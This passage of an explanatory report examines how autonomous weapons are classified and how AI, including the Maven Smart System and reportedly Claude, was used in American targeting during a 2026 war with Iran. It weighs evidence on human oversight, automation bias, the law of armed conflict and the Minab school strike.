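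| Phalanx, an American ship-defence gun, in automatic mode | The gun | The gun | Yes | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars | The munition, within an area its users chose | The munition | No, in the original model | Autonomous, unsupervised |
| Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, as reported in Libya | Disputed | The drone | Not without a data link | Unsettled |
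| Ukrainian quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | The pilot | The drone, which can steer itself if it loses the signal | Only while the signal lasts | Semi-autonomous |
| V2U, a Russian loitering munition in use since 2025 | Reportedly the munition | The munition | Not without a radio link | Autonomous, if the reports are right |
| Altius 600 and 700, American attack drones | The operator, from what the drone finds | The drone | Yes | Semi-autonomous as reportedly used, but capable of more |
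| Drones for Drone Dominance, a current Pentagon buying programme | Not publicly known | The drone | Not publicly known | Depends on the model |

The Pentagon classifies weapons as autonomous or semi-autonomous by who selects the target, so the categories are a poor guide to how much control anyone still has at the moment of impact. Nobody can call back a Spiderweb drone that has lost its signal, but it is semi-autonomous because a pilot had already picked the target. A Phalanx is autonomous because it selects its own targets, even though sailors can stop it.

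### Older autonomous weapons

There is little doubt that Phalanx, which American warships have carried since about 1980, can operate autonomously. It combines a radar with a fast-firing 20 mm gun and is a ship's last defence against missiles. A missile skimming the waves may leave the crew only seconds to react, so in automatic mode Phalanx detects the threat, tracks it and opens fire without a human order. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt. The crew could stop the gun, but this did not prevent the burst.

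The Harpy is a clearer case of a weapon that nobody supervises. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which seems too cautious. The Harpy's users choose an area to search and a type of target, but the Pentagon's glossary does not count a type of target as a selected group. The munition selects the particular radar to hit. It can choose only among radars that are transmitting, but an attack on one can kill its crew. Armies have had the Harpy for decades, although there is little public evidence about particular attacks.

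Both weapons target things that are easy to distinguish from their surroundings. A fast missile heading for a ship looks like little else on radar, and a military radar emits signals that reveal its position. Finding a soldier or an ordinary truck among other people and trucks is much harder, so we can't learn much from either weapon's record about how well a machine would do it.

### Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people comes from a 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council on the civil war in Libya. According to Just Security's summary, Libyan government forces used the Kargu-2 drone to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between the drone and its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its Turkish maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out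 precision strikes with the Kargu-2 from start to finish.

A drone can attack without a data link and still be only semi-autonomous, if its operator marked the target, such as a truck, before contact was lost. It would be autonomous if it set off without a link and selected the truck itself. The two attacks would look the same from the ground. Distinguishing them would require evidence of how the target was selected, such as the drone's flight records or an account from the unit that launched it, and no such evidence is public. An army may therefore have used an autonomous weapon against people in Libya in 2020, but the public evidence does not confirm it.

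### Ukraine and Russia

Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the summer of 2026. Most of these attacks still need a lot of people. A typical team needs three to six members to hit one target with a single drone flown by video. One flies the drone, another watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to strike.

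Both armies want more autonomy mainly because jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut a drone's radio link to its pilot, and most drones then crash or drift away. Software that tracks a target during the last part of the flight solves much of this problem while leaving the choice of target to the pilot. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine.

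Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, used this mixture. Operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. Just Security reports that each quadcopter could adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and rank targets with its own camera and software, and explode on impact. Ranking targets within a group that an operator has already selected falls within the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. The software's contribution to the attack is unclear because the number of drones that lost contact and completed the attack on their own is not public.

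On the Ukrainian side, the nearest thing to a reported autonomous attack is still the unverified claim by the maker of the Saker Scout.

The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, is the most autonomous drone that either Russia or Ukraine is known to have used in 2025 or 2026. It can fly where jamming has shut out radio control, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved. This description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which can examine wreckage but also has an interest in stressing the danger. Wreckage is good evidence of what a drone can do but much weaker evidence of how a Russian crew set it up on a given day, because the crew could have loaded a chosen target before launch.

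CSIS gives two different answers on whether Russia's V2U drone is fully autonomous. Early in its paper, it says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy aboard the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Near the end, where it urges the United States to start experimenting, it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". CSIS is most likely using two standards. To count as genuinely autonomous by its own standard, a drone must be able to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and decide how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets. The V2U could meet the Pentagon's definition but not CSIS's.

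### American attack drones

The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which run on its AI platform, Lattice. They can recognise and track targets and hunt together under one operator. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop", which would make it a supervised autonomous weapon. But in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The company could probably remove this step without changing the drone much. Under the directive, a version designed to have an autonomous mode would need senior approval even if troops almost never used it.

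Just Security, which collected these details, also describes a simpler case, the Switchblade 600. Earlier versions could chase a selected target after losing the data link, but a human pilot flew them until the final dive. Just Security also mentions Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis that could eventually become fully autonomous weapons. The evidence on all these weapons is fairly weak because much of it comes from manufacturers, who have reason to stress autonomy when selling and human control when answering critics.

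The Pentagon now plans to buy far more drones. Besides Drone Dominance, it has the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. According to CSIS, the group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command working by 1 October 2027.

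The command's name is easy to misread, because its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, and an unmanned system does not necessarily pick its own targets. The money and deadlines show that the Pentagon wants many more drones soon, but not how many of them it will allow to select targets.

### Was The Verge right?

Under the Pentagon's definition, militaries have already developed fully autonomous lethal weapons, although The Verge wrote that they have not. Phalanx and the Harpy both select and attack targets once someone has activated them. Even if supervised weapons are excluded, the original Harpy still qualifies because nobody supervises it after launch. Both weapons can be lethal, since a weapon aimed at a radar or an aircraft can kill the people inside.

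The sentence is more defensible if it refers to weapons that can search a cluttered battlefield, tell soldiers from civilians and friends from enemies, and decide whom to kill. Public evidence does not establish that any army has a weapon that can do this reliably, though the V2U may be an early attempt. The talks in Geneva and the film "Slaughterbots" made this kind of weapon famous, so most readers of The Verge probably had something like it in mind. But the article did not state this narrower meaning, and a reader could easily conclude that machines have never chosen their own targets in war.

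The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon also doesn't require accuracy, so a crude drone that attacks the first warm object it detects would qualify. An army under enough pressure might use such a drone long before anyone could build one that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. A statement that autonomous weapons are "not yet developed" is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

### Language models and autonomous weapons

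None of the weapons in the table is known to run on a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models, such as Claude). The Congressional Research Service knew of no such American weapon in April 2026. Later accounts by Just Security, CSIS and DefenseScoop, the latest from December, describe none either. Classified work could have gone further.

One practical reason to expect this is that a small drone needs autonomy most when it has lost its radio link, and it then cannot reach a model running in a distant data centre. It needs software small enough to run on its own computer and good at a few tasks, such as recognising a vehicle and staying on course.

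A frontier model could more easily work one level up, in the software that directs many drones at once. CSIS expects such software to combine sensor reports, assign targets and decide when to strike, and soon to do so without a human operator in the loop. The drones themselves could be quite simple. CSIS therefore wants the Pentagon to treat the software as an autonomous weapon in its own right if it can select and engage targets once activated. Scale AI already promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. Just Security says it is unclear where this would fit among the Pentagon's categories.

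The 2023 directive applies awkwardly to such arrangements. If a program chose targets and sent drones to attack them with nobody approving the choice, the program and the drones together would seem to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. If an officer approved the program's list of targets first, the drones would be semi-autonomous, because an operator had selected their targets. They would then be exempt from the senior review, and the program might not count as a weapon at all.

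## What does AI do in American targeting?

The Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and data platform, presents possible targets to an officer for approval. Central Command relied on it in the 2026 war with Iran. Its AI detects objects in images, helps combine intelligence from many sources and suggests which forces could attack, but people approve the strikes. Claude was the system's language model during the war, and public evidence conflicts on whether it helped choose targets.

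### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, created Project Maven on 26 April 2017. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), assigned a small team to automate part of the analysis of drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State group. The team was to start with computer vision, software that detects and classifies objects in images. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days watching such video.

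Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the history of Project Maven, described its early years in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted Google to write the detection software and build a kind of Google Earth for war. The first trials, in Somalia, went badly. The software processed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using it. After more work, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, and opinions began to change.

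*AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter objecting to the contract in 2018. Later counts put the number at about 4,000. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology, according to RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'*. Several engineers resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, though its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it would continue to work with the military in other areas. The company dropped its objection to weapons work in 2025.

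Officials said publicly in those years that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson concludes from her reporting that targeting was always part of the plan. Work told her he saw AI as a way to achieve autonomy, both in software that identifies targets and matches them with weapons and in machines that cross the front line ahead of soldiers. If Manson is right, the employees who protested understood the project more accurately than officials publicly described it.

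Cukor then turned to Palantir, which developed a pilot version of the new platform over about six months in competition with other firms. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* also dates Palantir's arrival to shortly after Google left. Pigman's date of 2024 is too late. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a contract worth up to nearly $100 million that Palantir announced in September 2024, which may be the source of Pigman's date.

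The wider programme, which includes the detection software, is still called Project Maven. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see those detections alongside other data and act on them. It had more than 50,000 users by May 2026, according to Stanley, up from a reported 20,000 a year earlier. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, now use it.

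### One target, from detection to strike

Suppose Iran moves a truck-mounted radar to a new position. A satellite photographs the truck, a drone films it and another sensor picks up the radar's signal. Maven combines this data. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

A computer vision model searches the images and puts a yellow box around the truck. It labels the object and gives the label a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity. A high score means that the model found a close match with what it has learned to recognise, not that an attack would be lawful or useful. An analyst can confirm or reject the label on the same screen.

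Maven then shows the truck on a map with other information about the area, such as intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. An analyst can then see that the truck is emitting an air defence radar signal, which the photograph alone might not reveal. Much of the benefit at this stage comes from having the data in one place. Cukor has said that before such systems, his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

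If the truck looks like a valid target, someone nominates it, and it joins a list that staff rank by importance with the software's help. A radar that protects a missile base would probably rank above one at an empty airfield. Intelligence staff also keep a list of places that nobody may strike, such as schools, but it works only if the records behind it are current. The records were reportedly out of date for the school in Minab that an American missile hit on the first day of the war.

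An algorithm then proposes aircraft or other forces for the attack. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and the time they would need to strike. According to The Decoder's summary of a Guardian report, the system also recommends specific weapons, taking into account how many are in stock. An officer reviews the proposal and either authorises the strike or refers it to someone more senior. After authorisation, the user can issue the order from the same screen. A pilot or missile crew carries out the attack, and new images show whether the radar survived.

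That sequence best fits a target that appears during the fighting. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said 4,000 of the more than 13,000 targets American forces struck were of this kind, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). Planned attacks take longer to prepare. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes how a commander asks for options and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets. Specialists then match these with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, planners write a war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders. Maven can shorten at least some of this work.

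Manson counted six points in the Maven process where a person took part. When she was reporting in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike.

### What Claude adds

Maven could detect objects and combine data before it had a language model. Palantir's AI Platform later connected it to Claude, the only language model Maven had used when CSIS published its article in spring 2026.

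A language model lets analysts ask Maven questions in ordinary language, such as which radars have moved since yesterday. CSIS reviewed Palantir documents that describe tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and for building assistants that use an organisation's own data. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, told Manson that language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

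Other accounts say AI also helps with later steps. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, in *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, that Maven can draft summaries of intelligence reports and possible courses of action. That is typical work for a language model, though the spokesperson did not name one. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven with Claude can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

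| Step | Reported part of a language model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sensor data | None | No account mentions one |
| Detecting objects in images | None, because computer vision does this | CSIS |
| Combining intelligence | Summarises reports, answers questions, looks for patterns | Batir and the Pentagon spokesperson |
| Nominating and ranking targets | Disputed | Unnamed sources on one side, Joshi on the other |
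| Choosing forces and weapons | Drafts possible courses of action | The Pentagon spokesperson, who named no model |
| Approving the strike | None, because an officer decides | Vision of Humanity |
| Carrying out the strike | None | No account mentions one |
| Assessing the damage | Reviews damage reports | Klare |

The claim that Claude helped pick targets comes from a Washington Post report, which The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) carried on 6 March. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, two unnamed people told the Post that during the planning before the war, Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

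Defense One disagrees, citing Joshi's view that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps Maven's other parts work together, much like a sophisticated interface. It also calls Claude an add-on, because several of those parts are older than any language model. This shows that Maven can run without Claude, but not how much Claude influenced the results when Maven used it.

Both accounts could be true, since the Post's sources were describing Maven as a whole. If a planner asks for the ten most important radars, Claude might pass the request to an older ranking program and put the answer into words, or it might read the intelligence reports and rank the radars itself. The planner would see much the same list either way, but in the second case Claude would be recommending targets, whatever Palantir calls the function. Nobody has published records showing which method Maven used in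 practice.

### What the Pentagon has confirmed

Pentagon officials have spoken fairly openly about AI in the war but have said little about Claude's role. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that his forces were using various advanced AI tools, which he did not name, to sift large amounts of data. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes him as saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that the tools could turn hours or even days of work into seconds. At a briefing on 16 April he said humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

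Cooper was describing how his command works. Defense One goes further and writes that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, which is wrong because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons. Cooper's figure for speed refers to unspecified "processes", so we can't tell from it how long an officer spent on each target.

Stanley named the system when he told Congress on 14 May that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines from days to seconds. Later in the statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably refer to different tasks, but he defined neither task. His statement does not mention Claude.

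Anthropic's own list is still the clearest statement on the record about Claude's military uses, but the company wrote it before the war and did not describe any particular operation. Fortune reports that Emil Michael has spoken publicly about how heavily the Pentagon relied on Claude. Senator Mark Kelly's office has also said that American troops were using Claude in combat operations against Iran. Kelly sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee and may have seen classified information, but he does not speak for the Pentagon.

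The more detailed accounts depend on unnamed people. Five of them described the use of Maven in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Claude partly powers the American version, according to that report. Two sources separately told CBS News that the military was using Claude in the war. Together with the Palantir documents and Kelly's statement, these accounts leave little reason to doubt that Claude was running in Maven during the campaign. Claude's role in choosing any particular target is not publicly known.

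Usage figures indirectly support the first of these conclusions. The spokesperson told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of Maven, measured in tokens, rose by 4,425 percent, to about 45 times its earlier level, and at one point reached roughly 20 billion tokens a day. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. The military must therefore have used language models heavily. But the figures do not separate Claude from other models, or targeting from other work such as summarising supply reports.

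### What the strike counts measure

Central Command supplied most of the numbers from the war, and it counted every target its forces struck, whether or not AI was involved. Its first tally was 900 targets in 24 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post, and the figure later became "more than 1,000". WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* puts the total after two days at just over 1,250, so the second day was much slower. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the 38th day of the war, or an average of about 340 a day.

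CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the pace after the tenth day at 300 to 500 targets a day. CENTCOM's totals fit the lower end of that range. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000, an average of a little over 300 a day between the two dates.

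CSIS attributes these changes in pace mostly to the availability of weapons, aircraft and crews. On the first day, American forces worked from a target list that Central Command had long kept. They then slowed their strikes, probably to save long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. The pace rose again when Iran's air defences had weakened enough for aircraft to drop bombs costing less than $100,000 each. After that, aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original list was also running out, and new targets take time to identify and check.

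The figure of 1,000 targets therefore comes from the day when the military had the least need to find new ones. AI may have helped to build the list, put it in order or assign aircraft to the targets, but how much it helped can't be judged from the count. The 4,000 targets that Caine said American forces engaged in real time would be better evidence of AI's effect if the Pentagon published how long each engagement took and how those times compared with earlier wars.

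CSIS's article on Maven nevertheless describes the first day as a "tenfold increase over what was possible" before the system, but gives no calculation or earlier figure. The number may come from an unnamed NGA official in Manson's book, whom the article cites later. That official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Targeting speed measures staff work, and faster staff work does not necessarily lead to more strikes.

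A comparison of actual strikes gives a much smaller increase. Cooper called the opening of the war nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If American forces could manage about half as much in 2003, before Maven existed, the system cannot have made ten times as many strikes possible, though it may have made them much quicker to prepare.

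The best evidence that AI has reduced the staff needed for targeting comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. The army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The corps needed about 20 people, while the older cell had more than 2,000. But an exercise is easier than a war, and not all of the reduction was due to AI. The older cell's staff had to move information by hand between eight or nine separate systems, and ordinary software connecting those systems would have removed much of that work.

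RUSI's researchers also think that the method was not new, and list China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK among the other countries whose militaries use AI in targeting. Maven had already provided targeting information for American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, according to RTÉ. The researchers do consider the scale and pace of the American and Israeli operations in Iran new. Their view that people alone could not have kept up that pace is plausible but hard to test, given how many targets a large staff handled in 2003. Manson is more cautious and says that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

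By the time of the war, Maven could probably process targets faster than American forces could strike them. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's figures for its capacity, which are around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, while strikes averaged about 340 a day. In September, Stanley told a conference that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations around the munitions available over the next 90 days. According to Defense One, the Pentagon is now adding supply and budget data to Maven.

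## Does human approval amount to a human decision?

The American military says a person makes every final decision to strike. Critics of AI targeting mostly accept that a person gives approval, but doubt that the approval means much. If software proposes targets faster than people can examine them, an officer may approve a list nobody has properly checked. Much of the alarm about AI warfare rests on this argument, because a targeting system that people control in name only would have many of the dangers of an autonomous weapon.

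Tech Brew's March article *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* warns that human oversight seems to be shrinking to a "mere rubber stamp". It also describes "cognitive offloading", in which people who leave analysis to software for long enough get worse at catching its mistakes. More reviewers would relieve a shortage of time, but they would not help much if they had all got used to trusting the software.

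Admiral Cooper of Central Command promised in March that humans would always make the final decisions. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, discussed the missile strike that killed more than 150 people at a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. He believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This was his own assessment, since the Pentagon had not published its findings.

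The military and its critics could both be right, because an officer can give a valid order without thinking much about it. A more useful test is whether the officer would have rejected the target if it had been wrong. That depends on what the officer could see, how much time they had and how willing they were to overrule the software.

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever tools they use, but it does not explicitly require a person to approve each strike. Many of the detailed rules are in a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts its basic principles.

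Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A barracks normally qualifies, and a school does not unless an army is using it. If an attacker is unsure whether an army is using a school, the treaty requires the attacker to presume that the school is civilian.

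Even when a target is lawful, the principle of proportionality forbids commanders to attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a radar stands beside a block of flats. Software can estimate how much the radar matters and perhaps how many people live in the flats, but the law provides no formula for weighing one against the other, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

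The third principle, precautions, matters most for approval. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian. Janina Dill, an Oxford expert on the laws of war, told The New York Times that attackers must "verify the status" of what they target (Browne et al., 2026). In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council that the United States had apparently not taken all feasible precautions at Minab.

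The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest mistake can be lawful. Commanders may also rely on their staff, since one person could not check every photograph. No special rule covers reliance on software, but the same reasoning should apply. Commanders who have good grounds to trust a list may use it, but reading the list does not verify anything if they know that the records behind it could be years old.

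What counts as "feasible" also depends on who sets the pace. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond because the enemy chose the moment. The United States and Israel, however, chose when to start the war with Iran and how many targets to hit on the first day, so a shortage of time is a much weaker excuse for poor checks at the start of that war.

### How much time was there for each target?

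American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, which seems far too little for a careful decision. More reviewers would allow more time. The time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each of them works, divided by the number of targets. If more than one person must examine each target, that time is split among them.

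| Assumption | Time for each person to examine a target |
|---|---|
| One person examines all 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Twenty people share the targets and work for all 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| Twenty people share the targets and work for 12 hours each | 14 minutes |
| Twenty people work for 12 hours each, and two must examine every target | 7 minutes |
| Twenty people work for 24 hours, but staff have already checked 900 targets | 4 hours 48 minutes for each of the other 100 |

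The time available to review each target ranges from just over a minute to almost five hours, depending on assumptions that nobody outside the military can check. Tech Brew applies the figure of 20 people to the war in Iran, but that figure comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, and the number of reviewers in the war is not public. However many staff they had, a commander who had to approve every target personally would still have 86 seconds for each, unless they approved the whole plan at once after a briefing.

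If the 2,000 people who did similar work in 2003 had shared 1,000 targets over a full day, they would have had 48 hours of staff time for each target, about a hundred times as much as the 20 people would have. This comparison exaggerates the loss of scrutiny, because much of the 2003 staff's work was clerical. But they presumably spent some of their time spotting records that looked wrong, and it is hard to tell how much of that checking is still done.

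Many of the first day's targets came from a list that Central Command had kept for years, so staff could have checked them long before the war. An expert told Brumfiel (2026) of NPR that teams in the United States and Israel track and update thousands of targets across Iran. Checking targets early reduces the pressure on the day of the attack, but a check can be out of date by then, for example if a barracks has become a school.

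The Pentagon could settle much of this argument by publishing a few figures:

- how many people examined each target, and for how long
- how old the most recent image or report was when they did so
- how many of the proposed targets were wrong
- how many of the wrong ones the reviewers rejected

The last figure matters most, and the approval rate is a poor substitute for it. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Careful reviewers might catch 40 of the errors and approve the other 960 targets, while careless reviewers might catch only 10 and approve 990. The approval rates, 96 and 99 percent, are close, but the careless reviewers approve 40 wrong targets and the careful ones approve 10. An army could test its own reviewers by putting known errors in practice lists and counting how many they catch.

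Tech Brew reports that in American military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent for human analysts. This suggests that people who simply accepted Maven's labels would have made more mistakes than people who looked for themselves. The tests measured recognition of things in images, such as distinguishing a truck from a tree, so they don't show that 40 percent of Maven's proposed targets in Iran were wrong. Analysts can also reject a label or compare it with other intelligence, and the software may have improved since the tests.

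### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change their answers after receiving advice that the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI system.

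How much people deferred to the machine depended on their familiarity with AI, the difficulty of the task and their confidence in their own ability. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

This is good evidence, from a large sample, that automation bias depends on the user. It is weaker evidence about targeting officers, because the participants were members of the public who faced no real consequences and had no lawyer or senior officer to consult. Training might make an officer more sceptical than the participants were, while fatigue and the first day of a war might make the same officer less so. The result is still a reason for some concern about Maven, which has gained users so quickly that many of them probably know a little about AI but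 not much.

In an older combat case, from March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq for an enemy missile. The crew had very little time and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. A human in the loop could have held fire, but the crew had not been trained to expect the machine to be wrong.

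### Early use of Maven in Somalia and Syria

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after December 2017, when Maven's detection software reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Shabibi finds no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. If AI makes targeting more precise, as its supporters often say, civilian harm should fall when an army adopts it. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, published the analysis on 18 November with The Intercept, which ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

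A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that Maven caused the increase. Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, and American forces carried out more strikes in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017. Either change could have raised the number of deaths even without AI. Better reporting from remote areas could also make later years look worse. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan, which suggests that other safeguards were weak there too.

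The same problem affects any claim that Maven helped. Deaths might have risen even more without it, but nobody can show this from the public record. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike between strikes that used the software and strikes in the same months that did not. Outsiders can't run this test because the number of strikes that Maven aided is classified. Shabibi's analysis is therefore stronger evidence against confident claims of greater precision than against Maven itself.

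Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's contribution is fairly clear. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

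Maven correctly identified a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was about who was inside, which the software had not established. The commander made a decision, but he would not have considered this vehicle if the software had not flagged it. A detection system can influence who gets killed by directing a commander's attention, even when it makes no recommendation and labels everything correctly.

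### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has compiled a detailed record of the attack from dozens of sources. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children. A surviving teacher said the second missile struck less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for protection, and that the second missile hit that area too.

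Counts of the dead have moved closer together over time. Hours after the strike, Iran's state broadcaster put the toll at 40. Iranian state media later gave 168, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still reported at least that many in late March. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the figure to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. EconoTimes attributes both of these figures to a UN fact-finding mission, although another UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Some American politicians have used 175. The figure of 157 has the best support because it rests on names that others can check.

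Little doubt remains that the United States was responsible for bombing the school. Trump at first blamed Iran and suggested on 9 March that it might have Tomahawk cruise missiles. No American official has offered evidence for this, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. American military investigators concluded early on that their forces were probably responsible. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. By June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

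### Why was the school on the target list?

The school stood less than 100 yards from a Guard naval installation and had once been inside the same compound. Satellite images show that the school was walled off between 2013 and 2016. Images taken after the attack show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, so the missiles hit several buildings, including the school. This pattern suggests that someone used an old plan of the compound.

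In September Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. The fullest summary is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter. The article's headline goes further than its text, which lists three causes of the strike: old intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure.

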